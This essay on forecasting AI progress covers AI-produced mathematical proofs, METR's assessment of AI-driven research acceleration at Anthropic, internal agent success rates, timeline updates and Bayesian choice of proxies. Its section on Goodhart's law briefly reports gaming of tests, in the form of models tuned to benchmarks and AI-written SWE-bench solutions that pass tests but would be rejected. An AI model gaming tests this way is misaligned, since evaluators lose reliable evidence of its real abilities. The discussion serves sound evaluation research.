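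OpenAI's mathematics results in October are an example of what can happen without complete checking. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company published a large batch of results from an internal model, many with formal proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. Mathematicians also make sign errors, but they don't usually produce so many manuscripts at once for other people to check.

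It is much harder to tell whether Claude formed a new concept. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof", but someone still has to extract those ideas from the code. Rafael Harth thinks people manage long arguments by packing many steps into one concept, so he could argue that the proof takes 17 million lines because nobody did that packing. But Lean code is always longer than ordinary mathematical writing, so the length alone isn't enough to show whether Claude formed a new concept.

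A better test will come when mathematicians write a readable version of the proof. If they find that it depends mainly on a few unfamiliar definitions in the code, and that Claude introduced them, the claim that models can't form new concepts will be much harder to defend. If they have to invent the organising concepts themselves, Harth's view will look stronger. Tsvi could reply that the decisive concepts were Alpöge's, or that they already existed in the literature and Claude only combined them. Chat records from the search, unlike the finished proof, would help to answer that.

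Two other results make it less likely that the proof was a fluke. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the day of the Riemann announcement. In August, an unreleased version of Claude wrote a paper on a related question about primes. Anthropic describes that result as an unintended byproduct of a request about the Riemann hypothesis, and says Claude recommended that a number theorist check it. Alpöge was one of the two company mathematicians who checked it.

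*Scientific American* covered the August paper under the headline *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, and said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was reasonable to write, but the problem was solved three months later. A forecaster who waited for visible partial progress on the hypothesis would have had almost no warning. The general pace at which AI was solving open problems was a better guide than the state of this one.

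### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI may do unusually well at mathematics because a checker can verify whether an answer is right. Most short forecasts are about AI research, which has no such checker. The most detailed evidence on AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

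METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

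The true figure could be lower for several reasons. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Gregory Lewis objects that the points on a capability index may not be equal in size, and his objection also applies to "twice as fast".

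The choice of models also affects how fast progress appears to be. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes the acceleration clear. Outsiders who track only released models may therefore notice a change in pace months late.

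METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. There is no comparison group, so nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have moved over the same year if its researchers had worked without Claude.

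Readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80% either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR disclosed the removals and wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's outside judgement was careful and drew on much better access than usual, but the public has to take a large part of it on trust.

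The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at twofold acceleration. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thinks Anthropic may already have crossed its early warning threshold by then. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the acceleration was above or below 2.

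### Why a doubling of progress implies much faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out in three steps what a doubling would imply for the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on better methods, which let the same computing power go further. If better methods supplied half of past progress and computing power supplied the other half, and only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total:

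0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

If methods supplied two-thirds of past progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. With computing power unchanged, discovering methods twice as fast takes four times as much labour, and three times as fast takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

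The agreement between those two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tenfold figure depends on a simple formula that Cotra chose and on the assumption that AI caused the whole doubling. Researchers are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. But the argument explains why large gains for individual researchers can go with modest gains for a company, and why a company could report no acceleration while its staff felt much more productive.

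### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was by then writing most of its production code. According to the news site Decrypt, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

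Anthropic and Google both use AI to write most of their code, but only Anthropic measured a clear acceleration. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a bad proxy for the speed of research. Perhaps Anthropic's models are better at the tasks that limit the pace of research, or Anthropic reorganised its work around them earlier. The two companies also use different indices, which may explain some of the difference. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is roughly what one would expect if only some companies had sped up.

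On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. This may mean that the gains sped up within a few weeks, or only that AI contributes a lot to gains that still follow the old trend. He made the remark in an interview and gave no figure, so it is weaker evidence than a measured index. If the gains did speed up, the index should rise faster in the company's next reports.

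### How long a task AI completes inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about its own researchers' use of AI than any other company. For *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used a model to classify the tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents. The model estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

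According to the same report, OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so an agent that completed such a task only one time in five could meet it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, reports how often agents finished tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI reports that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed what they delegated, so better choices of task may explain part of the improvement. Success rates also varied widely by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated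 Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Figures on how much people use AI are easier to collect but less informative. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 3.1 in mid-August, but an agent can run all night without producing anything. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual users who had asked OpenAI's coding tool for at least one task of more than eight hours grew almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. That share is based on requests, and the agents may have failed at many of them.

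OpenAI's evidence on ideas is more interesting for the dispute about reasoning. In September, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out two months later, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about training. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Choosing what to try is hard-to-verify reasoning, which Harth calls Type B, and these interviews are some early evidence that models are beginning to contribute to it.

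### Naam's comparison with time horizons

Ramez Naam argues that such data contradict the forecasts based on METR's time horizons. Naam compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September, reconstructed from their scores on the capability index. The reconstructed horizon is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

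The curve METR fits to its own results gives a rough check on this. If each of OpenAI's two ranges stands for a task in the middle of it (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, on a logarithmic scale), the published success rates imply the following horizons:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
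| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points gives only a rough estimate, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data. Still, 16 minutes is close to Naam's figure of 12 for OpenAI, so that figure is plausible. The table also supports Naam's point about growth, since the 80% horizon barely changed in seven months. However, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 over the same period, doubling about every five months. That rate is between METR's original estimate of seven months and the 3.6 months in its November update. A forecaster could therefore find either stagnation or rapid growth in the same data, depending on the success rate they require.

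The ratio of 133 also depends heavily on the figure compared with OpenAI's 12 minutes. In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. If horizons at 80% success are a fifth to a tenth as long, as they were for earlier models, METR's measurements would imply about three to five hours, which is 13 to 27 times OpenAI's figure. The rest of Naam's gap comes from extrapolating an index. It is a fair criticism of people who extrapolate that way, but not of METR's measurements.

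Even the smaller ratio compares unlike things. METR times people who are new to a task. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for a researcher who knows the company's systems, a task it rates at 12 minutes might take a newcomer an hour. Correcting for that fivefold difference would leave a gap of only three to five times. Requests at work also fail for reasons unrelated to length. The researcher may have described the task badly, or the task may have been impossible. If 15% of requests were like that, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall, so its measured 80% horizon could be very short however capable it was. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections. METR mostly avoids them by using tasks that someone has completed.

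There are biases in the other direction too. Researchers presumably don't delegate work they expect an agent to ruin, which inflates the internal success rates. OpenAI's September data also left out uncertain outcomes, and vague research tasks probably produce more of those than bug fixes do.

Naam is right that a company that needs reliable agents can't plan its work around a 27-hour horizon. But the internal data don't establish that METR's trend is wrong. Someone could test that properly by giving METR's timed workers a random sample of OpenAI's real requests, with the background the agents had, and computing both horizons from the same tasks.

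### How a new proxy moved the AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project once considered METR's time horizon the best benchmark for predicting very capable AI. The project's forecast changed sharply in November, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) names a different measure, METR's assessment of Anthropic, as the largest single influence.

They forecast two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which has arrived when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could employ the best researchers in the world. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that the first milestone would come before 2029, and he expected it sooner than the rest of the group did. By 10 November, all of them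 thought the first milestone would probably come in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and they gave the second a 35% to 65% chance of coming before 2028.

They translate METR's findings into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the sum is:

1 + 0.80 × 0.9 = 1.72

They then use several methods to get from this and other company data to a date for the superhuman AI researcher:

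| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's judgement about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI multiplies their labour | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude leads | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
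| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson in which software improvements feed on themselves | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's main model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

None of the straight extrapolations uses a time horizon. The new measures are closer to full automation, the outcome being forecast, because a company where AI speeds up research already has a weaker version of it. A forecaster needs fewer assumptions to extrapolate from that speedup than from a score on programming tasks.

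The methods give similar dates, but they are far from independent. Most depend on data from Anthropic, and some on its employees' impressions or its own model's ratings. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but the Rundown AI notes that Claude supplied some of the ratings behind that figure. If Anthropic's numbers are too high, nearly all the dates are too early.

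The February 2027 date needs the most caution. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The date comes from keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate, so it relies on a small and unusual part of a model under which that estimate had been unlikely. It also largely assumes that METR's estimate is correct.

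A made-up example shows why that matters. Suppose an estimate as high as METR's would turn up 60% of the time if the true speed-up were at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were lower. Someone who began at 4% should then move to:

(0.04 × 0.60) / (0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.10) = 0.20

Someone who began at 30% should move to 72%, so the result depends heavily on whether the old model was at all reliable. The group has reasonably decided that its model was wrong, but that is also a reason to doubt the model's predictions about what happens next.

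The choice between METR's figures matters just as much. Using the 1.4 for all developers instead of the 1.9 for Anthropic would put the speed-up due to AI at about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. The report would then have been only a mild surprise, and could hardly justify moving a forecast by more than a year.

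Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence strongly supports the view that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately supports the view that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. Continued acceleration requires a loop in which better models add research labour, the labour produces more research, and the research produces better models. METR's findings suggest that the first link is much stronger than Davidson had thought. They also rule out the most extreme claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel out the extra labour. But the shortage could still slow progress later, when labour has grown much more than computing power.

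### Patel and Erdil on the same evidence

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shortened his AI timeline in November, and a major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published a week before the Riemann proof, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

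Ege Erdil had seen the same results and the Riemann proof by the time of a debate that Patel published on 27 November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Patel's and Erdil's dates are for different events. AI could match every kind of expert in 2030 while many jobs still could not be automated for lack of robots, permissions or customers, so the two are less than ten years apart on any single outcome that both would accept. Erdil's date is also sooner than the several decades Erdil argued for in 2025.

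Patel treats mathematics as an early case of what will happen to AI development, but people still disagree about how far success in mathematics carries over. The comparison works well for the parts of AI research that resemble mathematics, such as making a program run faster, where a computer can score every attempt. It is weaker for deciding which experiment should get a month of scarce computing power. Alpöge made that kind of choice himself when he decided where Claude should search. If a later model solves a comparable problem after someone types in only the problem's name, Patel's comparison will be much harder to reject.

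## Choosing a proxy for a particular forecast

Patel and Erdil saw much the same evidence in November and kept very different forecasts, so one more impressive proof would probably not bring them together. New evidence helps to settle a dispute only if the two sides expect different things from it. A forecaster who wants to learn from next year's results has to work out beforehand which results would count against which view. One way to do this is to:

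1. State the outcome and the date.
2. Say which kind of reasoning the outcome requires.
3. Write down what rival definitions of reasoning predict differently.
4. List candidate proxies.
5. Reject any that are saturated, easy to train towards or unlikely to be run, and prefer those that best separate the rival views.
6. Write the resolution criteria.
7. Fix in advance how each possible result will change the forecast.

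### From the outcome to a list of candidates

Even a detailed definition of an outcome can leave forecasters with choices that affect their estimates. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that can do the best human coder's job on AI research tasks, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. A forecaster still has to decide whether an unreleased system counts, whether the system must be in use, and whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown. Two people could give probabilities of 60% and 40% for the same outcome only because they treat the slowdown differently.

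The kind of reasoning a job requires determines which test results are relevant to a forecast. Lawrence and Maasch, whose first thesis is "Define, then measure", blame missing definitions for shifting goalposts. A forecaster can define the reasoning a particular job requires without settling what reasoning is in general. Tests without tools hardly matter for a job that consists of long calculations with a computer at hand, and most tests with an answer key matter little for one that consists of choosing questions. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite ability separately. AI research, for example, includes having ideas, designing experiments, writing code and interpreting results, and a single score for all four could hide which one holds a model back.

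The third step is easier with a prediction that has a cause and a date. The post *METR Time Horizons*, responding to METR's January 2026 revision, reports that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts) accounts for a sizable share of computing spending. Someone who thinks AI is now speeding up its own development would expect no slowdown. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so 2027 will be a better test of the two views than 2026 was.

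Saturation is usually easy to spot, but a forecaster who needs very high reliability can miss it. METR (2026) gives the example of a 99% time horizon. If faulty tasks keep every model's score at or below 98%, every model will have a 99% horizon of zero, however good it is. A proxy is easy to train towards if it has few tasks, their topics are public and a program can grade them.

Forecasters more often forget to ask whether anyone will run the test. When AI would beat people at the video game *Angry Birds* once depended mainly on whether anyone would try, because few researchers took an interest in the yearly contest. For long tasks, the obstacle is cost. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that each last 32 hours means paying for 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. If each task took a working month, the total would be about 16,700 hours.

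### Rules that settle the forecast

Resolution criteria have to cover odd cases. A question about whether a government will nationalise "an AI lab" could resolve as "yes" because the government rescued a failing carmaker that happened to own one. More often, the problem is that a number is missing or ambiguous. When AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) checked progress on RE-Bench in May 2025, it could give only an approximate score, read by eye from a graph and covering five of the seven problems.

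The same data can also give very different numbers. Naam's ratio of benchmark-based time horizons to the horizon inside OpenAI is 133 for the leading models on 1 September, but 33 when Naam matches the models. A forecast that "the gap between benchmarks and real work will be under 50" could therefore be judged true or false depending on which ratio is used, so the forecast's rules must name the models, the success rate and the date.

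They also have to name the type of task. Redwood Research's post on large software tasks puts time horizons on easily checked work at around 20 times those on METR's tasks, up from an earlier expectation of about 4 times, and says the ratio could plausibly be well over 100. For a given set of tasks, it is safer to forecast how fast horizons will grow than whether they will pass a particular length, since ErnestScribbler found that only the growth rate was robust.

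Thresholds cause problems when an estimate falls close to them, as METR's figure of 1.97 did to Anthropic's threshold of 2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Under a yes-or-no rule, a difference of 0.03 can change the answer, even though the uncertainty in the estimate is many times larger. Forecasters can avoid this by predicting the number itself, or by agreeing to leave the question undecided unless the whole uncertainty interval falls on one side of the threshold. The rules should also include a fallback, such as a vote by three named researchers, in case nobody publishes the result.

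### How well a proxy separates rival views

Forecasters can compare proxies using Bayes' rule. Suppose someone gives even odds that a gap in models' reasoning is closing rather than lasting. The gap might be between models' work on problems that a computer can check and their work on problems that it can't. The forecaster expects a certain result by the end of next year with 90% probability if the gap is closing and 30% if it is lasting. If the result arrives, the chance that the gap is closing becomes:

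(0.50 × 0.90) / (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.30) = 0.75

For a result that the forecaster expects with 95% probability if the gap is closing and 90% if it is lasting, the same calculation gives:

(0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.90) = 0.51

The 95/90 result is more likely to happen and might get bigger headlines, but it would leave the forecaster almost where they started.

The absence of a result is also evidence. Without the 90/30 result, belief that the gap is closing falls to 12.5%. Without the 95/90 result it falls to 33%, a substantial change, but one with only a 7.5% chance of happening. Starting from even odds, the average change in belief is half the difference between a proxy's two probabilities. That is 30 points for the 90/30 proxy and 2.5 points for the 95/90 proxy, so the 90/30 proxy is worth considerable extra effort and expense.

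The arithmetic also catches a common inconsistency. The beliefs after success and after failure, weighted by how likely each is, have to average out to the present belief. For the 90/30 proxy:

0.60 × 75% + 0.40 × 12.5% = 50%

Someone who would move to 75% after a success but stay at 50% after a failure should not be at 50% now.

Measurement errors make a proxy less useful. If an evaluator records a pass as a fail, or a fail as a pass, one time in five, the 90% and 30% chances of a pass become 74% and 38% chances of a recorded pass. A recorded pass then raises belief only to 66%.

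Forecasters can also ask other people which results would change their minds. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, describes interviews with 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters. These produced 75 questions whose answers would substantially change the participants' views about the risks of AI. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. The new questions due to resolve in 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. This suggests that popular questions are often poor proxies, though only eight people made the estimates. Metaculus invites the public to try the method in its *Conditional Trees* (2024), which pairs a question about near-extinction with four of the most informative indicators.

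### A pilot with conditional forecasts

In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey about automated AI research. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, first unconditionally and then supposing that AI had reached various milestones. They chose the experts for their experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and only one of them had a doctorate in computer science.

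The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which is how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model using only the older model's methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. For example, if it had tripled every year, it would have grown 729-fold over the six years. To match that in two years, it would have to grow 27-fold each year.

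| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Neither group expected to learn much from AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many already expected it by 2027. In the terms used above, it was a 95/90 proxy. The milestone of month-long projects narrowed the gap between the groups from 12 points to 2.5, and METR concluded that it resolves most of their disagreement about acceleration.

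But nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast was 20% overall and 20.5% if AI reached the milestone. An expert who gave both answers and thought the milestone 50% likely would have to forecast 19.5% without it, so the milestone would make almost no difference to them. Even if they thought it 90% likely, their forecast without it would be 15.5%. This check is rough because the two medians may come from different people, but month-long projects seem to have been a much better proxy for the superforecasters than for the experts.

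The groups disagreed about what would follow another milestone, a panel of experts agreeing that AI could replace human researchers. The surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration would then be more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

The groups disagreed most about the consequences. They forecast four extreme events, such as global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when supposing a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so the forecasts remained far apart. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, but the superforecasters were split on that. The superforecasters also doubted that AGI would cause such events, because they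 expected physical and technical barriers and human intervention.

METR calls the results only suggestive. On several questions, participants' answers differed by factors of hundreds or thousands, so one or two different participants could have changed some of the medians substantially. Some participants also seem to have understood the questions differently, despite careful definitions. But the design is good because it shows which results would bring people closer to agreement.

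### Will AI replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2028?

The AI Futures Project counts an AI as a superhuman researcher if a company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI. This is a reasonable definition of the outcome. Suppose the forecast counts unreleased systems and allows for a deliberate slowdown. Few companies would announce such a preference, so the rules could let a panel of outside researchers with access to the companies decide whether the test has been met.

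The job needs almost every kind of reasoning, but the dispute is about the part that nobody can check quickly. One view is that models are improving at that part as they gain experience and better training. The other is that they will stay weak at it for years because they can't follow rules exactly, lack a separate faculty for judging ideas or can't form new concepts.

The table compares three proxies, all due by the end of 2027 to leave a year to use the result. The percentages are invented, and the starting point is even odds.

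| Result by the end of 2027 | Chance if the gap is closing | Chance if it is lasting | Belief that it is closing, after success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics:** a model settles half of the 68 open Erdős conjectures within the benchmark's limits | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| **Judgement:** a model reaches a 50% time horizon of 40 hours on tasks such as designing evaluations | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
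| **Acceleration:** an outside evaluator finds a company's models improving four times as fast as before October 2025 | 70% | 35% | 67% | 32% |

The mathematics benchmark is the cheapest and clearest of these proxies. It would show whether models can find and complete long arguments on problems with no known answer. People who think the gap will last already expect models to succeed at this, because a computer checks each proof and somebody else chose the problems. Success would therefore do little to change anyone's mind about research. The easier FrontierMath tiers once seemed like useful milestones, but with scores at 100% on the hardest tier, they can't distinguish between the views.

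A time horizon on judgement tasks would test the disputed ability much more directly. Kinniment and colleagues have judgement tasks but no such horizon, and producing one would be expensive because evaluators would have to time people on the tasks and pay experts to grade the work. If nobody does this, a cheaper substitute is the share of AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff would use, which was zero in November. Either measure could reflect one organisation's tastes. Both would also miss some of what researchers do over a year, such as working with colleagues. METR doesn't know whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a person's job without a manager's feedback.

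Measured acceleration comes closest to the outcome, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning. A company could speed up fourfold because AI writes and runs experiments very quickly while people still choose them. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence on Anthropic comes from tasks with clear answers, and reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Someone would have to repeat the assessment, though, and would need a company's consent to do so. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment.

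Easier substitutes for an outside assessment are not very good. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, found that a staff survey about AI use was little help in judging the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and oddly framed, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Code counts are no better if taken at face value. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but far less than eightfold.

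The forecaster can now calculate how much each result would change the forecast. Suppose they give the outcome a 70% chance if the gap is closing and 20% if it is lasting. If they consider the two equally likely, their forecast today is 45%. Success on the judgement proxy would raise it to about 58% and failure would lower it to 26%, while success on the mathematics benchmark would raise it only to 46%.

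This calculation understates the value of the acceleration proxy, because faster research makes the outcome more likely even if models' judgement stays poor. A better calculation connects acceleration to the outcome directly. Suppose the forecaster expects a fourfold acceleration by the end of 2027 with 85% probability if AI is going to replace the best researchers by the end of 2028, and 26% if it isn't. The forecast of replacement then rises from 45% to 73% if the acceleration happens, and falls to 14% if it doesn't. With these numbers, the judgement proxy is the better test of the dispute about reasoning and the acceleration proxy is the better guide to the outcome, so a forecaster who can use only one has to decide which question to answer.

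A predicted figure is most useful if the forecaster publishes it before the result, because a surprise is then harder to explain away. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) looks back at reasons for expecting very fast progress that year and says such progress might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours, and progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

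A list of sources to watch would also help. When METR's report on Anthropic led many people to shorten their timelines, Mowshowitz pointed out that six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Anyone watching for that estimate should have made part of the change to their timelines in September.

### When developers aim at the measure

Once people have a reason to raise a score, the score tends to become a worse measure, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. In the arithmetic above, training towards a test raises the chance that a model passes even if the gap is lasting. If that chance rises from 30% to 80%, and the chance of passing if the gap is closing rises from 90% to 95%, a pass on the same questions raises the probability that the gap is closing from 50% to only 54%, instead of to 75%.

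One participant in the METR pilot expected this to happen to RE-Bench. Because it had few tasks and they didn't change, the participant thought some training towards the test was likely, "even if unintentional", and that models could reach the target score without gaining much transferable skill. Signs of the problem have appeared elsewhere. In March 2026 METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on most measures but not on WeirdML, which is also consistent with the problem.

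Companies may also have reasons to keep an estimate low. If crossing a threshold for research acceleration brings new obligations, a company may prefer a calculation method that puts it just below the threshold. A forecaster who uses a company's own estimate as a proxy should ask what the company would have to do if the estimate were higher.

The objection is weaker when the measure closely resembles the outcome. If a company successfully trains its models to design useful experiments, it has made real progress towards automating research. Measured acceleration seems safe for the same reason, since the company wants better models anyway. However, METR's public estimate relies heavily on an index built from benchmarks, so models tuned to those benchmarks could make progress look faster than it is.

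Evaluators can respond by hiding the tasks, but developers can still train on similar problems. The tasks also become harder to keep secret each time an evaluator sends them to a company's model, unless the company agrees not to store them. Outsiders can't check hidden tasks for mistakes, which is a serious drawback because reviewers have found many faulty questions in well-known benchmarks.

Another response is to keep writing fresh tasks. Nobody can leak the answers to questions about future events, because those answers don't exist yet. Earlier attempts to automate such questions drew on regular data such as weather and stock prices, which limited their variety. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes more varied questions in large numbers and later works out the answers. Forecasting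 also calls for judgement that is hard to check at the time. But next year's questions may be easier than this year's, so scores could rise even if the models haven't improved. Having the same group of people answer each new set would help to show whether the questions had become easier.

Using several proxies protects against the failure of any one if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose a result is 90% likely if a hypothesis is true and 30% likely if it is false. Two independent results of this kind would raise belief in the hypothesis from 50% to 90%. If both came from similar mathematics benchmarks, the second might add almost nothing, because whatever inflated one score would probably inflate the other.

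Judgement tasks and measured acceleration make a better pair, because graders' tastes and benchmark tuning are unrelated sources of error. If the two results are independent once we know whether the gap is closing, success on both would put the probability that it is closing at 86%. Success on judgement alone would leave it at 58%. Success on acceleration alone would lower it to 22%, and would most likely mean that AI had made research much faster while people still decided what to work on.
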